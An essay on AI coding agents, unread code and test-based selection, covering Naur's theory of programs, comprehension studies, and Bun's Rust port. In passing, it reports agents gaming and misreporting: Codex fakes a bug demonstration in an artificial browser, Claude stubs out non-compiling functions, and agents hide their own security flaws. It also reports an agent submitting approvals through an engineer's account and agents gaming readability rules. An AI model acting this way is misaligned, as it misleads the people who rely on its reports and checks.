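Cleanup also depends on the same tests as other changes to the code. Suppose one of the 20 lookups differs from the rest because charities pay no tax, and no test covers charities. If an agent merges all 20 into one shared function, the code will be tidier and pass every test, but it will start charging charities tax. An engineer who read the old code might have asked why that copy was different. A team that relies on agents for cleanup therefore needs better tests than one that leaves its old code alone.

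Anthropic's experiment with a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run, shows how much agents need tests when they build on their own code. A team of Claude agents wrote the compiler in early 2026, and it could build a working Linux kernel. Liu and colleagues count 3,957 commits by Claude and nearly 500,000 added lines within a few weeks. Compilers are unusually easy to test because large public test suites already exist, and the project relied on them heavily. Even so, Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, reported that new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked before. He added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting changes that broke existing code.

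This was one project with no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether tangled code caused the breakages or the compiler had reached the limit of what the model could handle. But as any program grows, each change has more features it could break. If a change has an independent 1% chance of breaking each existing feature, it has about a 10% chance of breaking at least one of ten features and about a 63% chance of breaking at least one of 100. Rerunning the old tests lets a team reject those changes and try again, but only when the broken feature has a test.

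## How teams stop understanding their own software

The charity exemption in the invoice service is safe only while somebody knows why one of the 20 lookups differs from the rest. The code shows that this lookup adds no tax, but not whether the reason is a legal rule, a favor to one customer or a mistake. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that this kind of knowledge is the main product of programming, and that code and documentation are secondary.

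### Naur's compiler

Naur called this knowledge a theory, using the word in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People have a theory of something if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the outside world and why it is written the way it is, and can see how a new demand fits the existing design. If embassies turn out to be exempt from tax too, someone who knows why charities are exempt can tell whether the same code should cover both.

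Naur's main example is a compiler that one group had built and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language on another computer. The second group received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the builders. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the documents discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity. The builders spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the builders' advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made it ineffective.

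The patches might well have passed every test. Programmers can usually make a given change in many correct ways, and Naur thinks that only someone with the theory can tell which ones suit the program. He doubts that anyone could write this judgment down as rules, because it depends on seeing that a new situation resembles an old one, much as people recognize a face.

Naur calls a program alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program can still run and produce useful results. Its death becomes visible when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur calls it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a theory from the documents alone, and advises a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

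Naur supports the argument with two cases from experience and no measurements. "Strictly impossible" also seems too strong if it means that nobody can learn an abandoned program. A few lines later, Naur says more mildly that revival is costly and that the new team's theory may differ from the original and may not match the code. This is easier to believe, and if it is right, a team that has never read its own program still has a problem.

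### Comprehension debt and cognitive debt

Sanglé-Ferrière (2025), in *The real problem with AI coding*, credits the software trainer Jason Gorman with the term "comprehension debt". The engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, defines it as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anyone understands. The computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey writes of "cognitive debt", which she stresses is in developers' minds, while technical debt is in the code. Researchers sometimes use a narrower definition, which Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, quote from a review by Tavantzis and colleagues. It counts only the understanding that a team lacks and needs for its present or future work, so code that nobody will ever have to change or repair carries no debt.

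A team can have either kind of debt without the other. A messy program whose author remembers every oddity has a lot of technical debt but little comprehension debt. The sound invoice service is tidy and correct, but if nobody on the team has read it, its comprehension debt is total. If the only engineer who knows a program resigns, comprehension debt rises sharply even though the code hasn't changed. Cleanup by agents can reduce technical debt while increasing comprehension debt, because an engineer who knew the old layout may not recognize the new one.

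Teams can mistake a loss of understanding for messy code. Storey taught a course in which student teams built software products over a semester. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something, and its members blamed messy code. When Storey looked into it with them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. The code may have been messy as well, so it is unclear how much each problem contributed.

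Osmani thinks comprehension debt is more dangerous than technical debt because technical debt shows up in slow builds and tangled dependencies, while unread code can look clean and pass its tests. As part of his remedy, Gorman argued on SE Radio's *Jason Gorman on the Effective Use of AI for Software Development* (2026) that the long-standing practices of small modules, continuous review and readable code matter more when a model writes the code.

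### How fast the unread code grows

Comprehension debt builds up whenever agents add code faster than people can carefully read it. Suppose five engineers each spend two hours a day reading, at 200 lines an hour. Together they read 2,000 lines a day, or 40,000 in a month of 20 working days. Suppose also that the team loses 5% of its understanding each month, because people forget or leave, or because agents rewrite code that someone knew. The reading and loss rates are assumptions, chosen to show how the quantities interact.

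| Time since the start | Lines the team understands | Share of the code, if agents add 5,000 lines a day | Share of the code, if agents add 2,000 lines a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40,000 | 40% | 100% |
| 1 year | 368,000 | 31% | 77% |
| 3 years | 674,000 | 19% | 47% |

In the last column, the engineers read every line the agents write, yet after three years they understand less than half of the system. The amount they understand stops growing when they lose their understanding of as many lines each month as they read, which happens at 40,000 / 0.05, or 800,000 lines, however large the system becomes. Reading twice as fast or halving the loss rate would double that ceiling.

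Some projects grow faster than the rate used in the table. The C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in about two weeks came to about 100,000 lines, not counting code they replaced along the way, and the five engineers would need 50 working days to read it once. The table also overstates how much the team understands, because it counts a line as understood if one person has read it. If the engineers divide the reading equally and one of them resigns, the team loses a fifth of what it knows about the code.

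Willison (2026) describes how Nathan Baschez asks the model for two versions of each plan, a technical one for the model and an entertaining essay that builds his own intuition. An engineer might understand a change several times faster with an explanation like this. But the essay only describes the plan, so someone still has to check whether the code follows it.

### The candidates nobody saw

Programmers who write software themselves try approaches that fail, and remember why. Generate-and-select development loses this knowledge in a way that ordinary AI-assisted coding doesn't. Naur counts unwritten alternatives as part of the programmer's theory of the program. A programmer calls a program simple by comparing it with other programs that could have done the same job, and those exist only in the programmer's understanding.

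Under best-of-N, agents write the alternatives, but the team deletes them. Suppose one rejected version of the invoice service kept recent invoices in memory to save time, and failed a test because it sometimes showed a customer an out-of-date total. The selector recorded only a failure. A year later the service is slow, and an engineer asks an agent to keep recent invoices in memory. An engineer who had debugged the first attempt would have remembered the problem. The test will catch the mistake again if it is still in the suite, but nothing will catch it if the fault showed up only in a timing run or a scenario that the team has since retired.

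Storage is cheap, so a team could keep every losing candidate and its test results, but reading them would take a lot of time. With ten candidates for each change, agents write 50,000 lines a day to add 5,000. At 200 lines an hour, reading all 50,000 would take 250 person-hours a day. An agent could summarize why the losing candidates failed, which would give the team some of what it would have learned by reading them.

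A record of failures still wouldn't explain why the winning candidate was chosen. If four candidates pass and the selector picks one at random, the system has that design only by chance. An engineer who later asks why the service stores its dates in an odd format may be looking for a decision that nobody made. A model will probably generate a plausible reason if asked, and the team could then keep the format as if it were a requirement.

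No one has measured any of this yet. The available experiments compare people working with and without AI, and none involves choosing among many candidate programs.

### What people learn when a model does the writing

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomized experiment at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers were asked to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, some with access to an AI assistant. On average, the engineers with the assistant learned less. Anthropic reports that they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand, and that the gap was largest on debugging questions. They also saved little time, taking about 23 minutes instead of about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

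Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. According to Osmani, those who delegated the code writing scored below 40%, while those who asked the assistant about concepts scored above 65%. However, participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious engineers who would have learned more anyway. The quiz also tested knowledge of a library shortly after first use, which is quite different from understanding a system one maintains for years.

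In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe, then asked them about their own programs. The study compared an agent that edited the code directly with a chatbot that gave only short generic snippets, so students using the chatbot had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students using the agent worked faster and more accurately but did much worse on the questions. For instance, they were worse at picking which of two equivalent snippets was in their program.

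Some of those questions test memory more than understanding. When students were shown a snippet of code and asked how a given change would affect the page, the agent's users did not do clearly worse. This is arguably the skill closest to maintenance. In another task, students had to extend their programs without the agent. The agent's users did slightly better overall because they started from better code, but among students whose first programs were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. Students who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

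The experiment most relevant to unread code, by Oertel and colleagues, measured how well people find faults. Thirty-five students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short Java method alone and another with a chat model, and read only the description of a third task. The experimenters then planted four faults in each program a participant had written and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them without running the code or using other tools.

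| Participant's experience of the code | Planted faults found | Lines wrongly marked as faults (share of all markings) | Seconds per fault found, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote it alone | 88.5% | 2.4% | 32.5 |
| Wrote it with the chat model | 80.0% | 3.4% | 41.6 |
| Had never seen it | 66.9% | 12.7% | 87.2 |

The comparison between the top two rows is fairly favorable to AI. The chat model saved participants about ten minutes of programming, and looking for faults afterwards took only 30 seconds longer. A developer would have to debug such a method about 20 times before the extra debugging time cancelled out the time saved, although they would also miss more faults each time.

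An engineer who has to repair a program chosen by a selector is in the same position as the participants in the last row. A model had written two of the three ready-made solutions, so the drop from 80% to 66.9% mostly reflects whether participants had worked on the code, and to a lesser extent who or what wrote it. Even prompting a model, then checking and pasting its code, roughly halved the time per fault. Five participants thought that their own mistakes while programming had shown them where to look, and that kind of knowledge is lost when a selector discards the losing candidates.

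These were single methods, and the model was a small open one. The gap may be smaller for a real repair team, which can run the program and ask an agent for help, but it is probably larger for a large system. Participants didn't use the time they had saved to check their work more thoroughly. One summed up the approach as "tests pass, zap, done", and screen recordings showed that participants ran programs and tests about as often with the chat model as without it.

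Other small experiments had mixed results. Oertel and colleagues cite two. In one, by Alakmeh and colleagues, 21 people showed no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. In the other, by Qiao and colleagues, GitHub Copilot improved 15 people's performance on an existing codebase but not their comprehension of it, though people who checked its output often understood more. So people who write less of the code usually seem to understand less of it, but how much less seems to depend on what they do instead.

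### What engineering leaders report

In July and August 2026, the research firm Coleman Parkes surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. The survey was conducted for Undo, which sells debugging tools, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). The leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineers fully understand it, Stokel-Walker reports in *AI code causes real world production outages* (2026). They also estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code.

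Eighty-one percent of leaders also said that their organization had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. This is the leaders' own judgment, and the article cites no investigation that traced an outage to AI-written code. The survey doesn't compare AI-written code with code that people wrote, much of which must also have reached production before anyone but its author understood it. Leaders also may not know how well their engineers understand the code, so the 35% is best read as a sign that leaders are worried.

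New Relic, which sells monitoring software, reports similar evidence in *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026). In its survey, 62% of technology leaders said their teams confidently release AI-generated code without checking it line by line. Most rated this code higher than human-written code at review, but 78% reported more incidents after release. The increase could be due to teams releasing more code.

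### The case for leaving code unread

The programmer Vivek Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, accepts that it is dangerous for a team to lose its understanding of a system, but thinks complaints about cognitive debt leave out the benefits of forgetting. Borrowers take on mortgages deliberately, and a startup may sensibly ship code it will have to repair later. Haldar sees the history of programming as a series of layers, each of which lets people stop thinking about the ones below.

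The favorite example is the compiler, which produces machine code that programmers rely on without inspecting. Haldar expects people to treat some agent-written code the same way, keeping the specification and regenerating the program when they need it. He thinks this already works for some classes of app, but not yet in most cases, because agents still make mistakes.

A compiler starts from source code that already settles what the program does, whereas an agent given a specification in English has many choices left to make. Better agents won't automatically remove this difference. Osmani observes that two engineers who follow the same specification will produce systems with many visible differences. Suppose the specification of the invoice service leaves 20 small decisions open, such as how to round a total, and an agent repeats its earlier choice 95% of the time. A regenerated version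 then matches the old one on all 20 only 36% of the time. This hardly matters for a prototype, but customers will complain if their invoice totals change by a penny. Nobody seems to know how often regenerated systems differ in ways that users care about. A team could find out for its own product by having agents build it twice and comparing the two versions on recorded requests.

Nobody ever understood the whole of a large system. Storey describes fragments of a program's theory as spread across the minds of many developers, sometimes thousands. Companies have also long run programs whose developers left years ago. Naur's account allows for this, since a program he calls dead can keep producing useful results. With generate-and-select development, however, it may be that nobody holds even a fragment of the theory, even on the day of release, and this can be true of a whole product instead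 of one neglected part.

Whether that is a bad choice depends on how much of the code people will ever need to understand. In the fault-finding experiment, people took about twice as long per fault in code they had never seen as in code they had produced with a model. If understanding code later takes twice as much effort as understanding it early, a team saves effort by waiting whenever it will eventually need to understand less than half of its code. That is plausible for many products, so Haldar has a good case on effort alone. But this calculation leaves out what happens to customers while engineers read unfamiliar code during an outage, and a team can't reliably tell beforehand which parts it will need to understand.

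Agents may make the late reading much easier, or unnecessary. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) gives models a faulty Python program and a description of its task, and asks for the line with the planted bug. Its title describes frontier models as having reached the accuracy ceiling on such problems. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026), however, finds that agents can struggle to understand code. Both can be right, because finding a planted bug with a task description is easier than explaining why a large system is designed the way it is. Agents also tend to answer only what people ask. Those that Sun and colleagues tested could usually find their own security flaws on request, but rarely mentioned them unprompted.

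Researchers could run a more demanding test based on Naur's compiler example. They would give an agent a program and all its documents, ask for an extension, and have the original designers judge whether the result fits the design. FrontierCode comes fairly close to this, since maintainers write the criteria. Even the best model scores below 50% on it. A score near 100% on large changes would be strong evidence that an agent can keep a design intact by working from the text, whatever Naur thought possible. That evidence would apply only to projects that still have maintainers to write the criteria.

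Naur partly supports the case for rebuilding. Forty years ago he recommended rebuilding a program over reviving it, and agents have since made rebuilding far cheaper. But he expected the new team to form a theory of the program while solving the problem again. If agents do the rebuilding, the company gets a new program that is as unfamiliar as the old one. It may also lose fixes made over years of use that nobody added to the specification, such as the exemption for charities.

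The last argument is that users need software that behaves well and don't care whether anyone understands it. This seems right about users' interests, since a customer loses nothing if the owners of a correct and secure invoice service don't understand how it works. But the owners still have to establish that it is correct and secure, and the tests described in earlier sections often failed to do so. People must also know which behavior they want. Osmani gives the example of items on a screen that turn completely transparent when a user drags them, a fault that nobody would think to write a test for. Someone who understands the business has to decide whether embassies pay tax, even if nobody ever reads the code that applies the rule. As a team's tests and specifications get stronger, it needs to know less about the code but more about the business and people that use it.

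Haldar raises a problem with requiring more approvals as a response to unread code. In a 1983 paper on industrial control, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes over the routine parts of a job and leaves people to handle rare emergencies, for which they no longer get practice. An engineer who skims agents' changes all day, looking for an occasional mistake, has this kind of job. Bainbridge's argument applies equally to a team that reads nothing and must step in when its agents can't fix an outage. How much that matters depends on how often agents fail at repairs, and companies don't publish that figure.

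### Who answers for code nobody has read

A customer whose invoices leak will hold the company responsible, and the company can't pass the complaint on to a model. Within the company, it is less clear who is responsible. Oertel and colleagues cite a focus group run by van Heesch and colleagues, in which the 22 participants saw cognitive debt as a risk to the organization. They worried about accepting responsibility for parts of a system they didn't fully understand, and they treated this concern as separate from losing their skills.

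Responsibility for a change usually falls to the engineer who approved it. But an engineer who approves 40 changes a day, each 200 lines long, would need 40 hours a day to read them at the 200 lines an hour assumed above, so the approvals can't show that anyone read the code. Osmani argues that engineers who approve code they don't understand still endorse it, and so spread the liability without anyone noticing. At Manji's company, an agent had submitted some of the approvals through Manji's own account, so a name on an approval doesn't even prove that the person gave it. Osmani also predicts that when software fails in hospitals or government services, a company won't be able to excuse itself by explaining that AI wrote the code and nobody fully reviewed it.

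Naur wanted companies to treat programmers as responsible professionals, with a standing like that of engineers and lawyers, because only programmers could explain and justify a program. Someone who has not read a program can't be responsible for it in that sense, but can still answer for how the team chose it, much as a factory manager answers for products that other people assembled. They would need to know which tests the program passed, how many candidate programs failed them, and which harms the tests didn't cover, and they would need the authority to stop a release. Engineers at StrongDM can take only this kind of responsibility, because the rules there forbid people to write or review code. It has some value to customers if the engineer can show them records of what was and wasn't tested, and the results, but when a failure falls outside the tests, the engineer will know no more about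 its cause than the customers do.

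## Better ways to choose: stronger tests, proofs and required understanding

The most direct remedy is to make it harder for wrong programs to pass. If 10% of candidate programs are correct and 5% of the wrong ones pass the tests, 69% of passing programs are correct. Cutting the 5% pass rate to 0.5% raises that share to 96%.

Hand-written tests rarely achieve such a cut, because each covers one input that somebody thought of. In random-input testing, also called fuzzing, a program generates the inputs, often millions of them, but somebody still has to know the right answers. Property tests avoid this by checking a rule that every answer must obey. For the invoice service, one rule is that only an invoice's owner ever receives it. A test program could create 1,000 customers with 100 invoices each, sign in as a random customer and request a random invoice. The invoice belongs to someone else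 99.9% of the time, so the first request will almost certainly expose the unguarded candidate. A second rule, that a newly created invoice comes back with its original total, exposes the memorised candidate just as quickly.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the rule. If the test program picks a customer and then one of that customer's own invoices, the unguarded candidate will pass a million tests. Random tests can also easily miss rare combinations. Suppose a fault appears only when an invoice has a discount, a foreign currency and a refund, and each occurs independently in 1% of random invoices. Finding the fault with 95% probability then takes about three million tests, or 23 if the generator includes each feature half the time.

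### A chip maker that tested instead of reviewing

Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes Centaur, a processor design company that relied almost entirely on random tests. It had roughly 20 designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines running tests around the clock. Nobody reviewed code by default, and hardly anyone wrote tests by hand. About 80% of the machines generated and ran new tests, while the rest reran old ones that had found bugs. A full run of the old tests took three months, so designers ran a ten-minute selection before each change. By Luu's account, the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Testing took up about 55% of its effort.

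This is one engineer's recollection, but it suggests that a company can leave code unreviewed and still make a reliable product. To do so, Centaur employed as many test specialists as designers, and the specialists must have known in detail what the processor was supposed to do. They also had a manual that defined the result of each instruction, and few business products have one like it. Skeptics say the method suits only hardware, but Luu reports that it has worked on every kind of software they have named, though without giving defect rates.

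Agents make random testing much less work, but they don't yet do it well alone. Luu finds that a fuzzer written by a language model usually turns up real bugs within minutes, yet misses basic cases that a person in a hurry would include. As of June 2026, the models were poor at deciding how to vary inputs and at combining the conditions that trigger a bug, as the refund example requires. Luu has not managed to get agents to keep improving the tests without outside information, such as advice from a person or complaints from customers. One of Luu's pipelines gets this information from support tickets. For each ticket, agents propose a fix, which a person reviews, and try to add tests that would have found the bug. Luu warns that when agents ship hundreds of changes a day, anything the tests don't protect gets worse quickly.

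Agents' bug reports need checking too. Luu once asked OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had broken part of a user interface, and Codex produced a convincing video of the feature working before a certain change and failing after it. When Luu tried the same thing by hand, he found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure. Luu says that having several agents independently check each reported bug removes many false reports.

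### Agents against official test suites

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents find inputs that break wrong programs. The study used 106 problems from the contest site AtCoder and 20,375 submitted programs that the site's hidden tests had accepted. Each agent saw only the problem statement and one correct solution, then wrote tests, of which the researchers used up to 50 per problem. Codex's tests exposed 589 of the accepted programs as wrong (2.9%). Five agents together exposed 906 (4.4%), though no single agent exposed more than 597.

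The official tests were still slightly better overall. When the researchers reran them on 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 93.6% of the programs. The agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, and the same number of random inputs caught about 83%. Codex's tests missed 1,136 wrong programs that the official tests caught, so a team with a good suite should add agents' tests to it rather than replace it.

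A correct program can fail a test if the expected answer is wrong or the input breaks the problem's rules. Xie and colleagues therefore took each expected answer from eight accepted solutions, settled disagreements with slow programs that try every possibility, and had another program check that each input was legal. Of 729 repeatable failures from Codex's tests, they withdrew 125 because the expected answer was wrong and 15 because of harmless rounding differences. Across all five agents, they also dropped 1,094 programs reported as faulty that had failed only on illegal inputs. A team that skipped these checks and had an agent "fix" its code after every reported failure would break some correct programs. Few companies have eight independent correct solutions to compare, and solutions from one model are a poor substitute because they tend to share mistakes.

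Stronger tests also take more computing time. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski and colleagues chose among 64 candidates for each CodeContests problem.

| How they chose | Correct program chosen | Candidates checked per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full test suite | 20.7% | 3 |
| Ten tests, then a small model that ranks the survivors | 18.1% | 66 |
| Ten tests, then the most common survivor | 17.1% | 121 |
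| The ranking model alone | 6.3% | 23 |

Most of the benefit in the second row came from the ten tests. A team that cares about accuracy can use a few quick tests to discard obvious failures, then run the full suite on the remaining programs. This saves time without losing accuracy, because a program that fails the quick tests would have failed the full suite anyway.

### Planting faults to test the tests

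Mutation testing shows which faults a test suite would miss. A tool makes small changes to a working program, such as deleting a line or turning "less than" into "at most", and runs the suite on each altered version. If it deletes the ownership check from the sound version of the invoice service, the three original tests still pass, which shows that none of them tests ownership. An agent can then write the missing test.

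If a suite catches 180 of 200 planted faults, it misses 10%. That is a fair estimate of f only if the planted faults resemble the ones agents make. Some planted changes don't affect what the program does, and someone has to separate those from real faults the suite missed. Running a ten-minute suite on 1,000 altered versions takes one machine about a week.

Mutation testing plants faults in existing code to see whether the tests catch them, which limits its use in generate-and-select development. If a candidate has no ownership check, the tool can't delete one, so the tests could catch every planted fault and still not detect that the check is missing. Planting faults in several passing candidates would help if at least one contains the check, because deleting it there would show whether the tests cover it.

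### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

When a team replaces an existing program, the old version can supply the right answers. The best-documented example from 2026 is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs with over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory errors kept causing crashes. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such errors. The work took 11 days in May and cost about $165,000 at public prices.

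The agents revised one program until it passed, so the port shows what a strong selector can miss but not how the number of candidates matters. They had two references, the old code and Bun's test suite. One Claude translated each file, and two others compared the result with the original and looked for faults. The test suite, written in TypeScript, could run on either version and made nearly 1.4 million checks on one Linux system alone. Before merging the port, Sumner waited until every test passed on all six platforms, confirmed that the tests were really running, and read much of the code beside the original.

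A weaker test would have let shortcuts through. When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, Claude replaced some of the functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. Even the good tests sometimes gave the wrong result for the new program. One gave Bun a file with 25,000 nested tables and required an error, because the old version ran out of a certain kind of memory. The Rust version used less of that memory, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (michaellady, 2026), an outside analysis made with AI research agents, treats a late change to the nesting tests as a sign that the suite was being fitted to the new code. The change seems justified, but nobody could tell that without understanding the test.

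Sumner reported 19 known faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line checked a condition and also added a file to a list. The Rust compiler keeps that kind of check in debug versions but removes it from released ones, so the released version never added the file and live page updates broke in some projects. In another case, the old program ignored a stray last byte in some text, while the new one crashed. An agent had also left a placeholder of 64 where the original used 2,048, which cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

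michaellady's analysis recommends running the old and new versions on the same random inputs and comparing the results, which the port's workflow didn't do. The comparison would almost certainly have caught the stray-byte crash, since half of all random texts in that format have an odd length. It would probably have missed the file-name limit, because few random tests create 270,000 long names.

Comparing a new program with the old one also can't reveal faults that both share. In the week of the merge, Bun patched 36 security problems that attackers could reach, according to the changelog *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026). Some may have come from the Zig version, since a faithful translation copies flaws too. Michaellady reports that the team dropped three automatic fixes from that batch. One created a new memory error, one stored data that could disappear while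 still in use, and one didn't fix the security problem.

Copying a trusted program can introduce a flaw. In version 1.4.1, Bun fixed how one function checks a website's certificate. The function had compared the certificate with a name supplied in the request instead of the address the program was connecting to. This matched one part of Node.js, the older tool that Bun imitates, but it was insecure in programs that take the name from their users. Another part of Node.js checked certificates safely, so either behavior could have passed a comparison with Node.js, depending on which part the team chose.

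Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, objects that the tests can't justify this much trust. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why a suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be enough for a million unreviewed lines of Rust. Neither Kelley nor Sumner, who works for Anthropic, is neutral. Kelley is right about faults the suite doesn't cover, as the 19 regressions show. However, a port only has to be as good as the program it replaces, and the Rust compiler added a check that the Zig version never had. Prisma, an outside user, reran a script that exposed a memory leak. The old version was using more than 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the new one stayed near 118 MiB for 4,096 rounds.

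Much of the work fell outside the 11 days. Bun's first stable Rust release came 14 weeks after the merge. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) reports 2,475 open pull requests from the project's bot on July 27, and *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) puts the project's total at over 5,000 in August. For the release, Bun (2026) added 1,517 tests from the Node.js suite to those it runs on every change, which gave it a set of tests that neither Claude nor Bun's developers had written. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced a second port, a tool that checks TypeScript programs for errors. It passes all of TypeScript's own conformance tests.

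Anyone repeating this needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a large budget, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* The port therefore started from an understanding of the code. The team kept that understanding, which Naur called a theory of the program, because the Rust code follows the Zig code so closely that, in Sumner's view, anyone who understands one understands the other. A team building a new product has no old version to compare it with and no existing theory to start from.

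### Proofs that nobody has read

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One person reading 200 lines an hour would need more than 40 years of full-time work to read it. The result is still certain, and after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

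People still had to check that the claim given to Lean was the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers, every zero of the zeta function has real part one half. Stating this in Lean takes a few lines, using definitions already in its library. People also had to confirm that the proof added no assumptions.

For a claim stated this way, f is zero, so it doesn't matter how many attempts failed first, whether one model made them all, or how complicated the successful proof is. The remaining risk is a fault in the checker, which a long search might hit by chance, so it makes sense to run a second checker written by other people. A proof selected only for being correct also needn't stay unreadable. A version with only 76,000 lines appeared five days after the first, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer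 checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Software is harder because somebody has to write the claim to be proved. For the invoice service, it might be that a customer receives invoice n only if n exists and belongs to that customer. A program that always answers "not found" satisfies this claim, so the specification must also say that customers who request their own existing invoices receive them unchanged. Together, these two requirements rule out the memorised and unguarded candidates. They still allow a service that takes an hour to answer, or one that replies "not yours" and so reveals to a stranger that the invoice number exists. If the company's accountants need to see every invoice, the specification is wrong, and a program proved to meet it will deny them access.

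A model that misreads the task can write a specification with the same misreading and then prove that its program meets it. A person should therefore read the specification, which takes a minute for two sentences but could take weeks for a whole tax system. Trying the specification on programs known to be wrong, such as the one that always answers "not found", also helps. If a checker accepts a proof for one of them, the specification has a gap. Even a good specification relies on assumptions about the database, the operating system and the hardware.

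A team can get much of the benefit of proof by proving one important property and testing the rest. Bun's port to Rust did this for memory errors. Rust's compiler accepts ordinary code only if it can rule out certain faults, such as using memory after releasing it. When a program needs code the compiler can't verify, programmers can put it in a block marked "unsafe" and take responsibility for it. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated report from a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code.

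It also found functions wrongly labelled safe. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarizes a bug report from the same month about a file-path function that could leave the program pointing at memory it no longer owned, even if all the code calling it was safe. Such a function is like a false assumption in a proof, because the compiler's guarantee no longer holds for anything that uses it. The proposed fix was to label the function unsafe, which warns programmers but leaves them responsible for using it correctly.

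Testing can't fully close these gaps. Rust's documentation explains that Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and checks for violations, can show that code is faulty but never that it is sound, because it checks only the runs it is given. Before the merge, Bun's agents had also examined the compiled machine code and confirmed 23 places where the compiler had relied on guarantees that the program violated. By michaellady's count, they fixed 22 and missed one that was nearly identical to three they had fixed.

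A partial proof is still useful because it reduces how much code people need to read. By July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were in unsafe blocks. At 200 lines an hour, reading those would take 135 hours, compared with 3,900 for everything, though a reader must also check the nearby code that each block depends on. The compiler's guarantee doesn't cover whether Bun runs JavaScript correctly. The port used no theorem prover to check that, so the evidence for it still comes from the tests.

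### Selecting for more than one quality

Most qualities can't be proved, but a team can at least measure them and include them in the choice. Suppose it picks the best of 16 candidates, and readability has a correlation of −0.2 with speed, as in the earlier example. The table shows the average change in speed and readability, in standard deviations, if the team adds a readability score to the speed score with equal weight.

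| Selector | Speed | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Speed alone | +1.77 | −0.35 |
| Speed plus a perfect readability score | +1.12 | +1.12 |
| Speed plus a score that has a 0.5 correlation with true readability | +1.19 | +0.40 |

Even a mediocre measure turns the loss into a gain, though the improvement in speed is about a third smaller. The calculation assumes that the score's errors are random, but an agent that can see the score may find ways to raise it without making the code more readable. For example, a common rule limits each function to ten decisions. An agent can satisfy it by splitting a long function at an arbitrary point, leaving two pieces that make sense only together.

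Sumner had a similar problem with workarounds, which Claude had begun to justify in long comments. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the workarounds stopped within hours. But an agent could pass that rule by keeping the workaround and deleting the comment, which would be worse. It would be harder to fool reviewers who compare the code with the original.

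Some qualities shouldn't count toward a total score, because a program could then make up for a missing ownership check by being very fast. It is safer to require every program to pass the security tests and rank only those that do. Each further requirement shrinks the pool. If half the working candidates meet each of four independent requirements, only one in 16 meets all four. If the model makes the same security mistake every time, no candidate will pass, and the team has to change the task description or fix the code instead of generating more. Liang and colleagues found that security tests lose some of their value as a check when agents can see them, so the team should keep some hidden.

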